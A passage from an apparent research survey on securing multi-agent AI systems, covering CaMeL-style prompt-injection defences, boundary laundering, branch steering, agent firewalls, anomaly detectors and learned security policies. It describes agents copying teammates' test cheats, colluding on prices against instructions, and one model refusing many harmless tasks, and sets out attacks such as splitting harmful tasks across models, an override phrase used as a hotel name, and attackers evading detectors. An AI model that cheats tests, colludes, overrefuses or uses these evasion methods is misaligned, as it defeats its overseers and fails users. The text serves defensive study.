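This failure is hard to address with adversarial training because the harmful input is ordinary work from a legitimate teammate. A perturbation set built from injected commands wouldn't include it, and a test of the agent by itself would show a low rate of cheating. Developers could add accepted cheats to the training examples, and resistance seems achievable, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. But models may rank differently in other settings. Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, so the rates may be quite different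 for other kinds of work.

### Safe agents in unsafe combinations

A system can also fail when no agent is compromised and none has copied bad behaviour. Schroeder de Witt argues that security is non-compositional, meaning that individually safe components can form an unsafe system.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves a version of this claim. It represents a system as a set of capabilities and rules for combining them, such as "anyone with $a$ and $b$ can obtain $c$". Two agents can together reach a forbidden goal that neither can reach alone if a rule combines a capability from each. For example, one agent may be able to read customer records but not send them outside the company, while another can send messages outside but can't read the records. If the first passes a summary to the second, the data can leak. This can happen without either agent misclassifying an input or obeying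 an injected command, so making each agent more resistant to attack doesn't rule out the leak.

The theorem shows that such combinations can exist but doesn't estimate how common they are. The same framework includes an efficient way to compute which capabilities an agent can safely acquire in a given deployment. This calculation requires a list of the capabilities and the rules for combining them, and in an open system the list can become outdated whenever another organisation changes its agent.

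Schroeder de Witt describes an experiment in which an attacker divided a harmful programming task between two models. Claude 3 Opus, a capable model that refused harmful requests, did the difficult but innocent-looking parts, and a weaker model without working safeguards did the rest. The pair succeeded 43% of the time, compared with less than 3% for either model alone. These are old models, but the method doesn't depend on finding an input that defeats the stronger model's training.

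In another set of experiments, language-model agents chose how much to produce in simulated markets, like the two firms in the earlier example. They settled on collusive prices even though each agent's instructions prohibited collusion. Adding written rules had no measurable effect, but a system that monitored the agents and imposed penalties reduced the collusion.

Small errors can build up as well. In an experiment from 2025 or earlier that Schroeder de Witt recounts, GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles. The share of factual questions it could answer correctly from the text fell from about 96% to below 60% by the eighth rewrite. A loss of about 6% per rewrite would produce this drop, and every rewrite might pass a check that compared it only with the previous version.

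*Seven Security Challenges That Must be Solved in Cross-domain Multi-agent LLM Systems* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to agents owned by different organisations. An agent that is harmless alone may leak secrets when an untrusted agent sends it messages. Teams of agents may also form and dissolve during use, so nobody can test every combination in advance. The paper describes adversarial training as helpful but incomplete, because attackers quickly devise new methods. It is a position paper and supports these claims with scenarios and earlier work instead of new experiments.

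### Disturbances in systems near instability

Schroeder de Witt also argues that a system close to instability can turn a local disturbance into a global one. The contagion model shows how this could happen. When $R$ is below 1, the average outbreak, counting the first agent, has a total size of

$$1+R+R^2+\dots=\frac{1}{1-R}.$$

The average outbreak is five agents at $R=0.8$ and 100 at $R=0.99$. With 4% transmission, an increase from 20 contacts per agent to just under 25 is enough to cause this 20-fold growth, although no agent has become easier to attack. Conversely, a modest improvement from adversarial training can greatly reduce the damage when a system is near the threshold.

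On 6 May 2010, US shares lost about $1 trillion in value within 15 minutes while trading volume rose to almost eight times the previous day's level. Later studies concluded that high-speed trading algorithms made the crash worse by exploiting temporary imbalances, but did not cause it. Automated traders can therefore amplify a shock, but these algorithms were much simpler than today's AI agents, so we can't infer from this crash how often AI agents will do the same.

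The survey's epilogue presents a more ambitious claim as a "tentative future vision". Some theories hold that collective intelligence emerges at the "edge of chaos", a state between rigid order and randomness. If future networks of AI agents operate there to gain flexibility, Schroeder de Witt expects small attacks to spread quickly and standard verification to work poorly. Defences that ignore this balance could push the network into chaos or make it too rigid to function well. This argument is based on general research into complex systems and epidemics. The epilogue cites no measurement of how close any network of AI agents is to such a state, or of whether being close makes the agents more capable.

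## Limiting what a compromised agent can do

If an attack takes over an agent with probability $p$ and can then cost the owner at most $C$, the expected loss per attack is at most $pC$. Adversarial training reduces only $p$, but a defender can also reduce $C$. Suppose an agent can pay out at most €10,000. At the attack success rates for CODEL's Qwen model (36.4% before training, 4.2% after), training would lower the limit on the expected loss from €3,640 to €420. A rule outside the model that caps total payouts at €500 would lower it to €182 without training and €21 with training. If someone then finds an attack that always works, even a trained agent can lose €10,000 unless the cap limits the loss to €500.

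The general principle is least privilege, which means giving a component only the permissions that its task requires. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that designers should treat the model as untrusted, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs. Separate software, called a reference monitor, checks every action the model requests against a policy and blocks any that the policy doesn't allow. This protection requires a correct policy and a monitor that the model can't bypass, but it doesn't depend on how the model responds to an attack.

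### How CaMeL works

A fixed list of permissions suits an assistant poorly, because the assistant needs to send email for some requests and not for others. CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, derives the possible actions from each request. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its main steps:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. It never sees the emails, web pages or other data that the program will handle.
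2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program, makes the tool calls and stores the results as variables.
3. When the plan needs something from a piece of text, the interpreter passes the text to a second, quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return a value, such as a date or an amount.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and with who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their restrictions.
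5. Before each tool call, a policy function inspects the tool, its arguments and their labels, then allows or refuses the call.

The first step gives a guarantee called control-flow integrity. Write $P(u)$ for the plan that the planning model produces from the request $u$, and $s(u,a)$ for the sequence of tool calls the agent makes when an attacker has put text $a$ in the data. Then

$$s(u,a)\in\mathrm{Paths}\big(P(u)\big)\quad\text{for every } a.$$

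The set on the right doesn't depend on $a$, so it is the same for a ten-word injection as for a ten-page one. Nobody has to choose a perturbation set or search it for the worst case. The guarantee holds even if the attacker completely controls the quarantined model's answers, because those answers can't add a step to the plan. An injected message also can't make the agent forward it to other agents unless the plan already forwards the text.

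The attacker can still influence which path the agent takes and what values it uses. A plan with $b$ yes-or-no branches and no loops has at most $2^b$ paths, and all of them should be acceptable to the user. The guarantee also assumes the request and tool descriptions are trustworthy, so it doesn't cover the malicious tool descriptions in Schroeder de Witt's example.

### A payment and a hostile email

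Suppose a user asks an assistant to pay Harbour Supplies the amount on its latest invoice. The plan is to look up the supplier's account in the user's address book, find the supplier's latest email, have the quarantined model extract the total, and call the payment tool. The real invoice is for €480, but an attacker has taken over the supplier's mailbox and can write anything in the email.

Nikolaou and colleagues give an example of a strict policy, which forbids a payment if the recipient or the amount comes from an untrusted source. A looser policy might still require a trusted recipient but accept an untrusted amount up to €500.

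| Content of the email | Strict policy | Looser policy |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction to make a second payment or forward the mailbox | No effect, as the plan has no such step | No effect, as the plan has no such step |
| A new account number | No effect on the recipient, which comes from the address book | No effect on the recipient, which comes from the address book |
| A total of €4,800 | No payment | No payment |
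| A total of €500 | No payment | The supplier receives €20 too much |
| The honest total of €480 | No payment | The supplier receives €480 |

If the planning model had written a plan that took the account number from the email, both policies would block the payment. Under the looser policy, the assistant could still send the wrong amount to the right account. Under the strict policy, it can't pay even a legitimate invoice without help. It could ask the user to confirm the amount, but the user would have to check it against something other than the assistant's summary. A hostile email can still corrupt a quarantined model's summary, as Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) point out in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*.

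A limit on each payment may not limit the total. If the user asks the assistant to pay every invoice that arrived today, the plan contains a loop, and the attacker can send 100 invoices for €500 each. Each payment passes the looser policy, but the total is €50,000. CaMeL's policies check only one tool call at a time. CaMeLoT, a system by Nikolaou and colleagues, addresses this limitation by checking the whole plan before any of it runs. It can also enforce rules about order, such as requiring approval before a certain action. It assumes that a loop could run any number of times, so it sometimes rejects safe plans.

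### Writing the policies

The looser policy in the example works only because someone chose €500. That number plays much the same role as $\varepsilon$ in adversarial training, but it limits the damage instead of the attack. The owner of a bank account probably knows more about acceptable losses than about future attacks.

Policies are harder to write for agents than for ordinary software. A phone app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list in advance the permissions it needs. An agent receives a new, often vague task with every request, and the task may change as the work proceeds. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes generating a policy from the request and formally verifying it, but concedes that checking whether a policy matches what the user meant is an open problem.

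People also make mistakes when setting permissions. The same paper describes how the coding agent Claude Code required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown servers, but mistakenly exempted one that an attacker could use to leak secrets such as access keys. Larger systems are more likely to have such gaps. Tallam and Miller (2025), who work for a security company, argue in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that organisations with hundreds of tools will end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules. They propose a central set of reusable rules, with human approval only for riskier actions, because people who see too many prompts start approving them without reading.

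### Labels and their cost

CaMeL's labels are a form of information-flow control, which governs where data may go after an agent has obtained it. Costa and colleagues use two kinds of label. A confidentiality label lists who may read a value. If Ana, Ben and Caro may read one document and Ben, Caro and Dev may read another, only Ben and Caro may read a summary of both. An integrity label records whether a value is trusted, and any value derived from an untrusted one is also untrusted. One policy allows consequential actions only if they are based only on trusted values, and another allows a message to go only to people who may read everything in it.

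FIDES chooses each step after seeing the result of the last one, rather than fixing the whole plan in advance, but hides untrusted results from the planning model. This helps with tasks such as "read my emails and set up a meeting if someone asks for one", where the next step depends on untrusted data. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model's answer to yes or no, which gives the attacker one bit of influence over the plan. With $k$ such answers, the attacker can choose among at most $2^k$ combinations, compared with an effectively unlimited number if the planning model reads the email itself.

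On AgentDojo, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent running GPT-4o. With policy checks, none succeeded against that agent or against FIDES. But Costa and colleagues labelled a data field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it, so the test doesn't measure how well people would label data without knowing the attacks. The table gives the share of tasks each agent completed without an attack. The last column is the share of tasks in which the right actions depend on data the agent reads.

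| Task type | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with policy checks | FIDES with policy checks | Tasks that depend on data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 43.8% |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 42.9% |

Hiding untrusted data recovered part of the lost usefulness in every domain except travel, where the policies blocked little and GPT-4o struggled with the hidden variables. With o1, a stronger model at the time, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Better models won't recover all the lost usefulness, however, because many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policies are meant to prevent. The user may well want this done, but the labels can't distinguish a safe file from a malicious one.

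### Plans with many branches

An agent that operates a computer through its screen faces this problem at almost every step, because the planning model can't predict exactly what the screen will show. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) has the planning model write out responses to the situations it can anticipate. The resulting plans average about 40 branches, compared with about four for CaMeL on AgentDojo.

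The test used 109 tasks that an undefended agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved. The restricted version solved 31 of them (28%) on the first try and 62 (57%) within five tries. The often-quoted figure of 57% of the original performance is the five-try result. The restricted version also used about 1.88 times as many tokens.

More branches also give an attacker more to choose from. Foerster and colleagues found that misleading content on the screen could steer an agent into a harmful branch of its own plan, an attack they call branch steering. The attack doesn't violate control-flow integrity, because the planning model wrote that branch. They tried cross-checking the screen against the page's underlying code and asking a second model for confirmation, but attacks got past both.

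*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) describes a system called COBRA, which limits in advance what each branch may do. It blocked 1,289 of 1,312 attack cases from four benchmarks, or 98.2%. Setting limits in advance moves part of the difficulty back to writing policies, since the limits for each branch have to be right before the agent has seen the screen.

### CaMeL with several agents

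The guarantee for one agent doesn't automatically extend to a group. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents that each ran CaMeL. A coordinating agent could call a database agent and a notification agent. The user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack, and the researchers planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outsider.

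The injection had no effect on the first two agents' plans. But the coordinating agent put the summary into its message to the notification agent, whose planning model treats such messages as its user's request. The planted instruction was now part of a trusted request, so the notification agent added the email to its plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They prove that it is possible in any hierarchy of two or more agents that has at least one untrusted data source and lets agents freely pass results to one another.

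The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into instructions and data. The interpreter rejects the instructions if any part of them derives from a tool's output. The receiving agent's planning model can't read the data. The data keeps its labels, so policies can still apply after it reaches the next agent.

The MultiAgentDojo benchmark measures the effect by splitting AgentDojo's tools among two to four specialised agents under a coordinator. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 949 test cases with injections. Each cell in the table gives the result with no CaMeL, then with CaMeL on each agent separately, then with multi-CaMeL.

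| Model | Attack success rate | Tasks completed, no attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% / 0.0% / 0.0% | 69.1% / 53.6% / 52.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% / 0.0% / 0.0% | 86.6% / 73.2% / 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% / 0.5% / 0.0% | 78.4% / 38.1% / 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% / 0.4% / 0.0% | 76.3% / 42.3% / 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% / 0.0% / 0.0% | 27.8% / 13.4% / 7.2% |
| Average | 12.9% / 0.2% / 0.0% | 67.6% / 44.1% / 35.5% |

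Protecting each agent separately stopped all but about nine of the 4,745 attacks. Those nine or so succeeded through boundary laundering. Multi-CaMeL stopped them too, but it lowered the share of tasks completed by almost nine more percentage points. These figures probably understate the extension's benefit relative to that loss, because the injections came from a benchmark for single agents. An attacker who aimed at the boundary, as in the job-applicant example, would probably succeed far more often against separately protected agents.

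GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so on this benchmark the restrictions lowered its score by 20.6 points with no measurable security benefit. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that the model is immune, since stronger adaptive attacks have succeeded against every frontier model in a large public competition. They also ran all the tests without any security policies, so the zeros in the table reflect only the fixed plans and the separation of instructions from data. They are little evidence of protection against attacks that change an amount or a recipient within a plan.

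Multi-CaMeL generally reduced usefulness less for stronger models. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because they resemble a security test. On the tasks it didn't refuse, its success rate fell only from 91.1% to 84.4%. On a second benchmark of 112 industrial maintenance tasks, multi-CaMeL lowered GPT-5.5's success rate from 87.5% to 79.5% and GPT-4.1's from 81.2% to 48.2%. Most failures occurred because an agent committed to a plan before seeing the data. In some cases, an agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for other dates, and the agent that called it continued without detecting the error.

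The existing interpreter can also miss a dependency when untrusted data decides whether a line of the plan runs, leaving a trusted label on a value that an attacker has influenced. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that multi-CaMeL inherits this flaw from CaMeL. Better tracking could fix this implementation fault, but until then the code provides a weaker guarantee than the design.

### Firewalls between different owners' agents

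Multi-CaMeL assumes a tree of agents with one trusted user at the top. Peters-Gill and colleagues leave open how to extend it to agents that communicate as equals. The purchasing agent, the supplier's agent and the bank's payment agent have no common authority to decide whose instructions count. The supplier can attach a "trusted" label to anything it sends, so the purchasing agent has to treat all of it as untrusted. The bank's agent can't rely on labels from the purchasing agent either.

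In *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (2025), Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues argue that defences with fixed plans fail when an agent negotiates, because it has to respond to what the other side proposes. They instead restrict the conversation with two filters that the agent's owner can install without anyone else's cooperation.

The first filter uses a language model to convert each incoming message into a form with fixed fields, such as a price, a date or a room type. Ordinary software then checks every field and deletes anything that doesn't fit. The filter also replaces names with placeholders, so the agent would see a hotel called "ignore previous instructions" as "hotel_3". An attacker may fool the model that fills in the form, but the form has no field for false urgency or hidden commands.

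The second filter makes the user's data less precise before the agent sees it. For example, it might replace a home address with "the Paris area". The filter never reads messages from outside, so the other agent can't influence it.

They tested the filters with 864 attacks in travel planning, property and insurance. For GPT-5, the share of attacks that extracted private data fell from 84.68% to 10.20%, and the share that manipulated the agent's actions or choices fell from 60.39% to 3.42%. The next table gives the travel results without and with the filters. Its last column is the share of the task's goals that the agent covered during the privacy attacks.

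| Model | Private data leaked | Agent manipulated | Task goals covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88.51% → 7.77% | 55.32% → 3.26% | 96.58% → 95.63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.77% → 7.25% | 4.35% → 1.10% | 95.17% → 98.21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.16% → 9.18% | 32.58% → 2.33% | 90.50% → 86.65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.56% → 8.08% | 18.95% → 1.15% | 83.12% → 96.24% |

The form provided most of the protection against manipulation. Alone, it cut the manipulation rate for GPT-5 to 1.09%, compared with 30.77% for the data filter alone. Against leaks, the two filters worked much better together than either did separately.

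The filters reduce usefulness far less than CaMeL does, and two of the four models covered more of the task with the filters than without. But these tasks suit the method, since a few hundred fields can describe most of what a travel agent needs to say. Abdelnabi and colleagues expect more difficulty in open-ended work such as programming, where much of the content is free text.

Someone also has to design the form and the privacy rules. Here a language model derived them from example conversations with two user profiles per domain. For GPT-5, leaks in travel planning were only slightly more common for profiles outside the examples (9.09%) than for those in them (6.36%). Most of the remaining leaks came from rules that allowed too much detail, such as an exact budget when a range would have been enough.

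About three-quarters of the remaining manipulation consisted of offers for genuine products that the user didn't need, mostly insurance. Such offers fit the form perfectly, as do lies about prices or ratings. Stripping the sales talk from around a lie may also remove clues that would have made the agent suspicious. Abdelnabi and colleagues reply that such lies are ordinary fraud, which markets already handle through booking confirmations, legal liability and reputation. They concede that future networks of agents may lack these protections, and suggest checking values against trusted sources and flagging implausible ones, such as a five-star hotel in central Paris for €30 a night.

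## Detection, adaptation and recovery during operation

A defender chooses a perturbation bound, a limit on compromised members or a spending cap before an attack begins, and any of these can be wrong. Other defences work while the system is running, by monitoring for misbehaving agents, changing the agents' rules after an incident, and restoring normal service.

### Robustness and resilience

Robustness is the ability to keep working during a disturbance, while resilience is the ability to regain acceptable performance after one. Bennis, Samarakoon and colleagues (2025), in *Resilient-Native and Intelligent Next-Generation Wireless Systems*, give the example of a network that can survive the failure of $N$ nodes but may break down if more fail. Making it survive the worst conceivable case would take an impractical amount of spare capacity. They argue that designers should expect some disruptions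 to cause failures and should plan for recovery. A system may recover by returning to its earlier state, which they call elasticity, or by reorganising to suit new conditions, which they call plasticity.

In *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) measured robustness as a team's total reward during a disturbance, and resilience as its total reward after the disturbance was removed, starting from the state the disturbance had left it in. The teams controlled robot hands, drones, traffic or the voltage of a power grid, all in simulators based on real robots or real data. Thirteen kinds of disturbance affected the agents' observations, their actions or the environment. The researchers ran 82,620 experiments, covering 18 tasks, 34 training configurations, 27 tests and five random seeds.

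A team can be robust without being resilient, and vice versa. In one task, two drones flew to separate targets. When an attacker slightly altered their observations, they got close to the targets but couldn't hold their positions. They flew normally once the interference stopped, so this team was resilient but not robust. In another task, two drones shared a target among obstacles, and they still reached it when the obstacles were larger and more numerous. But when they started again from the disturbed state, which was close to the target, one drone accelerated too fast and overshot, and both then struggled to settle. This team was robust but not resilient, apparently because the drones had usually started further away.

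Teams that cooperated well without disturbances also tended to be robust and resilient under mild ones, but this link weakened as disturbances became more severe. Robustness to one kind of disturbance did not reliably predict robustness to another. A team that coped with altered actions could fail when its observations were wrong, and a team that coped with small changes to every agent could fail when a single agent faced a large change. Image classifiers have the same difficulty with attacks outside the perturbation set used in training.

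Training settings had a larger effect than the choice of learning algorithm in nine of the 18 tasks. Choosing the best settings for each task raised robustness by 34.78% and resilience by 60.34% on average. These gains are probably overstated, because Li and colleagues chose the settings using scores under the same disturbances they used to measure the gains. The policies also stayed fixed during the tests, so the study measures elasticity and provides little evidence about plasticity.

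### Depth, duration and total loss

Three numbers describe most disruptions. If $Q_0$ is normal performance and $Q(t)$ is performance at time $t$, the depth is the largest value of $Q_0-Q(t)$, the recovery time is how long $Q(t)$ takes to return to an acceptable level, and the total loss is

$$\int \big(Q_0-Q(t)\big)\,dt.$$

Suppose two teams of warehouse robots each normally deliver 100 parcels an hour. After a disruption, team A delivers 80 an hour for ten hours and then recovers at once. Team B drops to 20 an hour but improves steadily and is back to normal after four hours.

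| Team | Depth | Recovery time | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 parcels an hour | 10 hours | 200 parcels |
| B | 80 parcels an hour | 4 hours | 160 parcels |

Team B recovers faster and loses fewer parcels, but team A is the better choice if a hospital needs at least 50 deliveries an hour. Li and colleagues' resilience score is a total, so a short, deep drop and a long, shallow one can have the same value.

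Bennis and colleagues add durability, which is how well a system maintains its performance after reorganising itself. This matters in a system that keeps changing. For example, a system disrupted every 24 hours works normally for 20 hours a day if recovery takes four hours, but never works normally if recovery takes 24, even though it would recover from any single disruption.

### Agents that watch their teammates

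Before a team can respond to a compromised member, it has to notice one. Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2023), in *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, propose a method that needs no central observer. After the team has finished learning its task, each agent trains a recurrent network for every teammate. The network predicts the teammate's next action from the agent's own observations. If it gives probability $p_t(a)$ to action $a$ and the teammate takes $a_t$, the score for that step is

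$$z_t=\log\frac{p_t(a_t)}{\max_a p_t(a)}.$$

The score is zero when the teammate takes the most likely action and negative otherwise. Dividing by the highest probability accounts for how confident the prediction was. An action with probability 0.3 scores −0.5 when the most likely action had probability 0.5, while an action with probability 0.01 scores −4.5 when the most likely action had probability 0.9. Each agent averages the scores over a window of recent steps and raises an alarm if the average falls below a threshold.

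The table shows how well this worked against two existing attacks. Each figure is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked episode looks more abnormal than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Task | Attacker controls one agent's actions | Attacker alters one agent's observations |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II, five agents | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| StarCraft II, ten agents | 1.000 | 0.999 |
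| Hunting a prey, three agents | 0.980 | 0.960 |
| Collecting food, five agents | 0.979 | 0.873 |

In the ten-agent game, where episodes last up to 150 steps, detection took fewer than ten steps on average, with almost no false alarms. It took relatively longer in the hunting task, where agents have only five actions and their early moves are nearly random.

Kazari and colleagues also built an adaptive attack. Its attacker knows the detector and learns to maximise

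$$-R_t+\sum_i\lambda_i\,z_t^i,$$

where $R_t$ is the team's reward and $z_t^i$ is the score that teammate $i$ computes. Larger weights $\lambda_i$ make the attacker more cautious. In three of the four tasks, avoiding detection meant doing less damage. In the food-collecting task, however, one attack did as much damage as an unrestricted attacker and was detected only about 20% of the time. Kazari and colleagues suggest two possible reasons: the agents may see too little of what their teammates see, or the task may need such precise cooperation that a small deviation ruins it.

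### False alarms when attacks are rare

Even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms. If a share $q$ of episodes contains an attack, and the detector flags a share $d$ of attacked episodes and a share $f$ of normal ones, the chance that an alarm is real is

$$\frac{qd}{qd+(1-q)f}.$$

Suppose an attacker interferes in 10 of 10,000 episodes and the detector catches 99% of attacks.

| Normal episodes flagged | Real alarms | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
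|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | About 10 | About 10 | 50% |
| 1% | About 10 | About 100 | 9% |
| 5% | About 10 | About 500 | 2% |

Monitoring more agents adds false alarms. Kazari and colleagues chose one possible victim in each task and had the other agents watch it. In a deployed team of ten, any agent could be the victim, so all ten would need monitoring. If each has an independent 1% chance of triggering a false alarm per episode, nearly 10% of normal episodes will contain at least one.

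Ordinary change makes this worse, because the predictors assume that teammates keep the same policies. If a predictor has learned that a teammate picks action 1 90% of the time and action 2 10% of the time, the average score is 0.1 × log(0.1/0.9), or −0.22, well above an alarm threshold of −0.6. If a software update then makes the teammate choose the two actions equally often, the average falls to −1.10, and every long enough episode triggers an alarm although nothing is wrong. In an open system, the teammate's owner may not announce the update.

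Some harmful behaviour is statistically indistinguishable from normal behaviour, so detectors that rely on statistical differences cannot find it. Schroeder de Witt notes that coordinated attacks can look harmless when an overseer views each agent separately.

### Rules learned from incidents

Detection becomes more useful if the system also learns from what it finds. CODEL does this by retraining the model against new attacks. Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Defense*, leave the model unchanged and give it written security policies. Their system, SED, works like this:

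1. When a task arrives, SED retrieves up to three relevant policies, along with the more general rules above them, and adds them to the agent's system prompt.
2. The agent carries out the task.
3. A judge, which is another call to the same language model, reads the full record and decides whether the agent did something harmful.
4. If so, SED stores the record and writes a policy stating when it applies, what warning signs to check for and how to respond.
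5. It merges the policy with similar ones or places it under a more general rule.

On AgentDojo, SED lowered the attack success rate for DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 49.0% to 0.42%, compared with 3.69% for the best alternative tested. When there was no attack, the agent completed as many tasks as it did without SED. The AgentDojo injections were static, though, and SED was less effective on DTaP, where 19–26% of injections in data still succeeded against the same model.

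Le and colleagues also tested SED against two adaptive jailbreaks, which rewrite their prompts in response to the agent's replies. SED cut the success rate of AutoDAN-Turbo from 98% to 17.8% and that of X-Teaming from 50% to 7.8%. A defence that had the same model check each action separately helped much less (87.8% and 47.4%), so adding a second model call doesn't by itself explain the gain. SED's advantage was smaller on Kimi K3, where it held AutoDAN-Turbo to 10.4%, compared with 12.2% for an existing defence, SafeHarbor.

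Most of the benefit of SED's learning may come early. In a test with GLM-5.2, X-Teaming succeeded on 23.4% of harmful goals without a defence, 13.4% when SED stopped learning after the first 100 goals, and 9.4% when it kept learning. But every goal in this test was malicious. If one task in 1,000 were an attack, an agent would handle about 100,000 tasks before encountering 100 attacks. Over those tasks, a judge that misclassified 1% of the harmless ones as attacks would produce about 1,000 false incidents, so most of the policies could be based on mistakes.

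Le and colleagues observed a mild form of this problem. Some legitimate tasks in the AgentHarm benchmark include steps that look harmful, such as paying an investigator through a hidden website. The judge marked them as harmful, and the resulting policies blocked similar legitimate tasks. Task performance was 66.9% without SED, 64.7% with a fixed set of policies learned from attacks, and 63.1% when SED also learned from the legitimate tasks.

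### Vaccines and artificial immune systems

SED can learn only after at least one attack has succeeded. Vaccination is meant to avoid this by giving agents experience of attacks in advance. Peigné and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, simulated teams in which malicious instructions spread from one compromised agent to the others. They gave agents false memories of having received such instructions and handled them safely. This reduced the spread, but the vaccinated agents also tended to cooperate less well. An agent that has learned to distrust unusual requests may also refuse legitimate ones from its teammates.

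*Agent-Native Immune System* (Shen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) combines many defences of this kind in a six-layer design, whose layers range from secure hardware to a network through which agents share vaccines. A vaccine can be a written rule or a small change to the model's internal activations or weights. When an agent detects an anomaly, the system generates candidate vaccines, tests them on examples of normal behaviour and distributes the ones that pass.

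The test measures what Shen and colleagues call the autoimmunity rate, the share of normal actions that a vaccine blocks. They suggest a limit between 1% and 5%. At 1%, an agent that takes 1,000 normal actions a day would have ten of them blocked. The test needs an up-to-date collection of normal behaviour, which is hard to maintain when other organisations keep changing their agents.

No experiments yet show that the architecture works. Shen and colleagues present it as a conceptual framework and list validation under realistic attacks as ongoing work. Their model of how vaccines would slow an outbreak also miscounts agents. Agents whose protection wears off leave the vaccinated group without returning to the susceptible one, and newly generated vaccines add agents to the vaccinated group without taking them from any other. The total number of agents can therefore shrink or grow for no reason.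 Published attacks on memory and tools support their claim that agents need protection during operation, but don't show that six coordinated layers would protect them better than simpler defences.

### Recovering shared beliefs

After a disruption, agents may be honest and working properly but still act on outdated information. *Logic-Driven Semantic Communication for Resilient Multi-Agent Systems* (Alshammari and Bennis, 2026) proposes a way for a network to correct its beliefs without a central controller. Each agent has a list of possible states of the world and predicts what it should observe. If its predictions are wrong often enough (in one experiment, at least 12 times in 30 steps), it starts gathering evidence to compare the possible states. Once one state leads the others by a set margin, the agent broadcasts it with a score for the strength of the evidence. The network adopts the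 state with the highest score.

Recovery time is the sum of the times needed to notice the change, gather evidence and spread messages. Requiring more evidence slows recovery but makes the new belief more likely to be right, and so more likely to last.

Alshammari and Bennis tested the method only in simulation. Agents repeatedly chose among 16 actions with noisy rewards, and the rewards changed abruptly at step 1,400 of 2,500. The next table gives results for 300 agents in a ring, each communicating with two neighbours. The methods without belief recovery adapt by gradually giving less weight to old rewards.

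| Method | Steps to recover | Messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent learns alone | 1,100 | 0 |
| Agents constantly share reward statistics | 650 | 1,500,000 |
| Belief recovery, messages only after a detected change | 950 | 54,000 |
| The same, but agents act on their own evidence at once | 410 | 54,000 |
| Belief recovery with constant sharing | 150 | 1,581,000 |

The isolated agents may not have recovered at all. The 1,100 steps in the first row are all that remained after the change, and the average reward was still lower than with the other methods.

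Sharing information also spread false alarms. In a 12-agent test with constant sharing, agents sometimes wrongly concluded together that the world had changed. The team's reward then fell by 10–25% for 40 to 50 steps. No such drops were visible when agents communicated only after detecting a change.

These results don't show how the method would handle a situation the agents hadn't considered, because their list of possible worlds included the true one. Like a perturbation set, such a list can omit the case that actually occurs. The disruption was also a change in rewards, with no attacker involved. A compromised agent could broadcast a false belief with a very high evidence score, and the highest-score rule would select it. Robust aggregation might limit this, but only up to some number of compromised agents.

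### Poisoned lessons, late recovery and isolation

A defence that learns during use can learn from data supplied by an attacker, as with test-time adaptation in image classifiers. The team in the earlier example might retrain its predictors every day to cope with software updates. A compromised teammate could then increase its use of action 2 by two percentage points a day. The action's share would rise from 10% to 50% in 20 days, but each day's average score would stay above −0.31, well above the alarm threshold of −0.6. A sudden change of the same size would have triggered the alarm.

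Written policies carry a different risk because SED's judge reads what the agent read, including any text from an attacker, and SED may later put a policy based on that record into the system prompt. An attacker's instruction that survived this process would move from untrusted data to the most trusted part of the agent's input. Le and colleagues cite other work in which poisoned memories compromised agents across sessions. An attacker could also try to make legitimate tasks look harmful so that the system learns to refuse them.

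A team can recover from a crash by restarting the agent, but it can't take back leaked medical records. Suppose a compromised agent pays out €500 per step and its teammates detect it after ten steps. The €5,000 is still lost unless the bank can reverse the payments. SED reacts even later because the judge reads the record only after the task ends. Defenders therefore need to limit irreversible actions in advance or delay them long enough for an alarm to arrive first.

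Acting quickly on alarms also risks removing honest agents. Kazari and colleagues suggest removing compromised agents promptly, but they don't measure how removals affect the team. If an alarm has a 9% chance of being real, removing the suspect is worthwhile only if leaving a compromised agent in place would do at least about ten times as much harm as removing an honest one. At 2%, the threshold is about 50 times.

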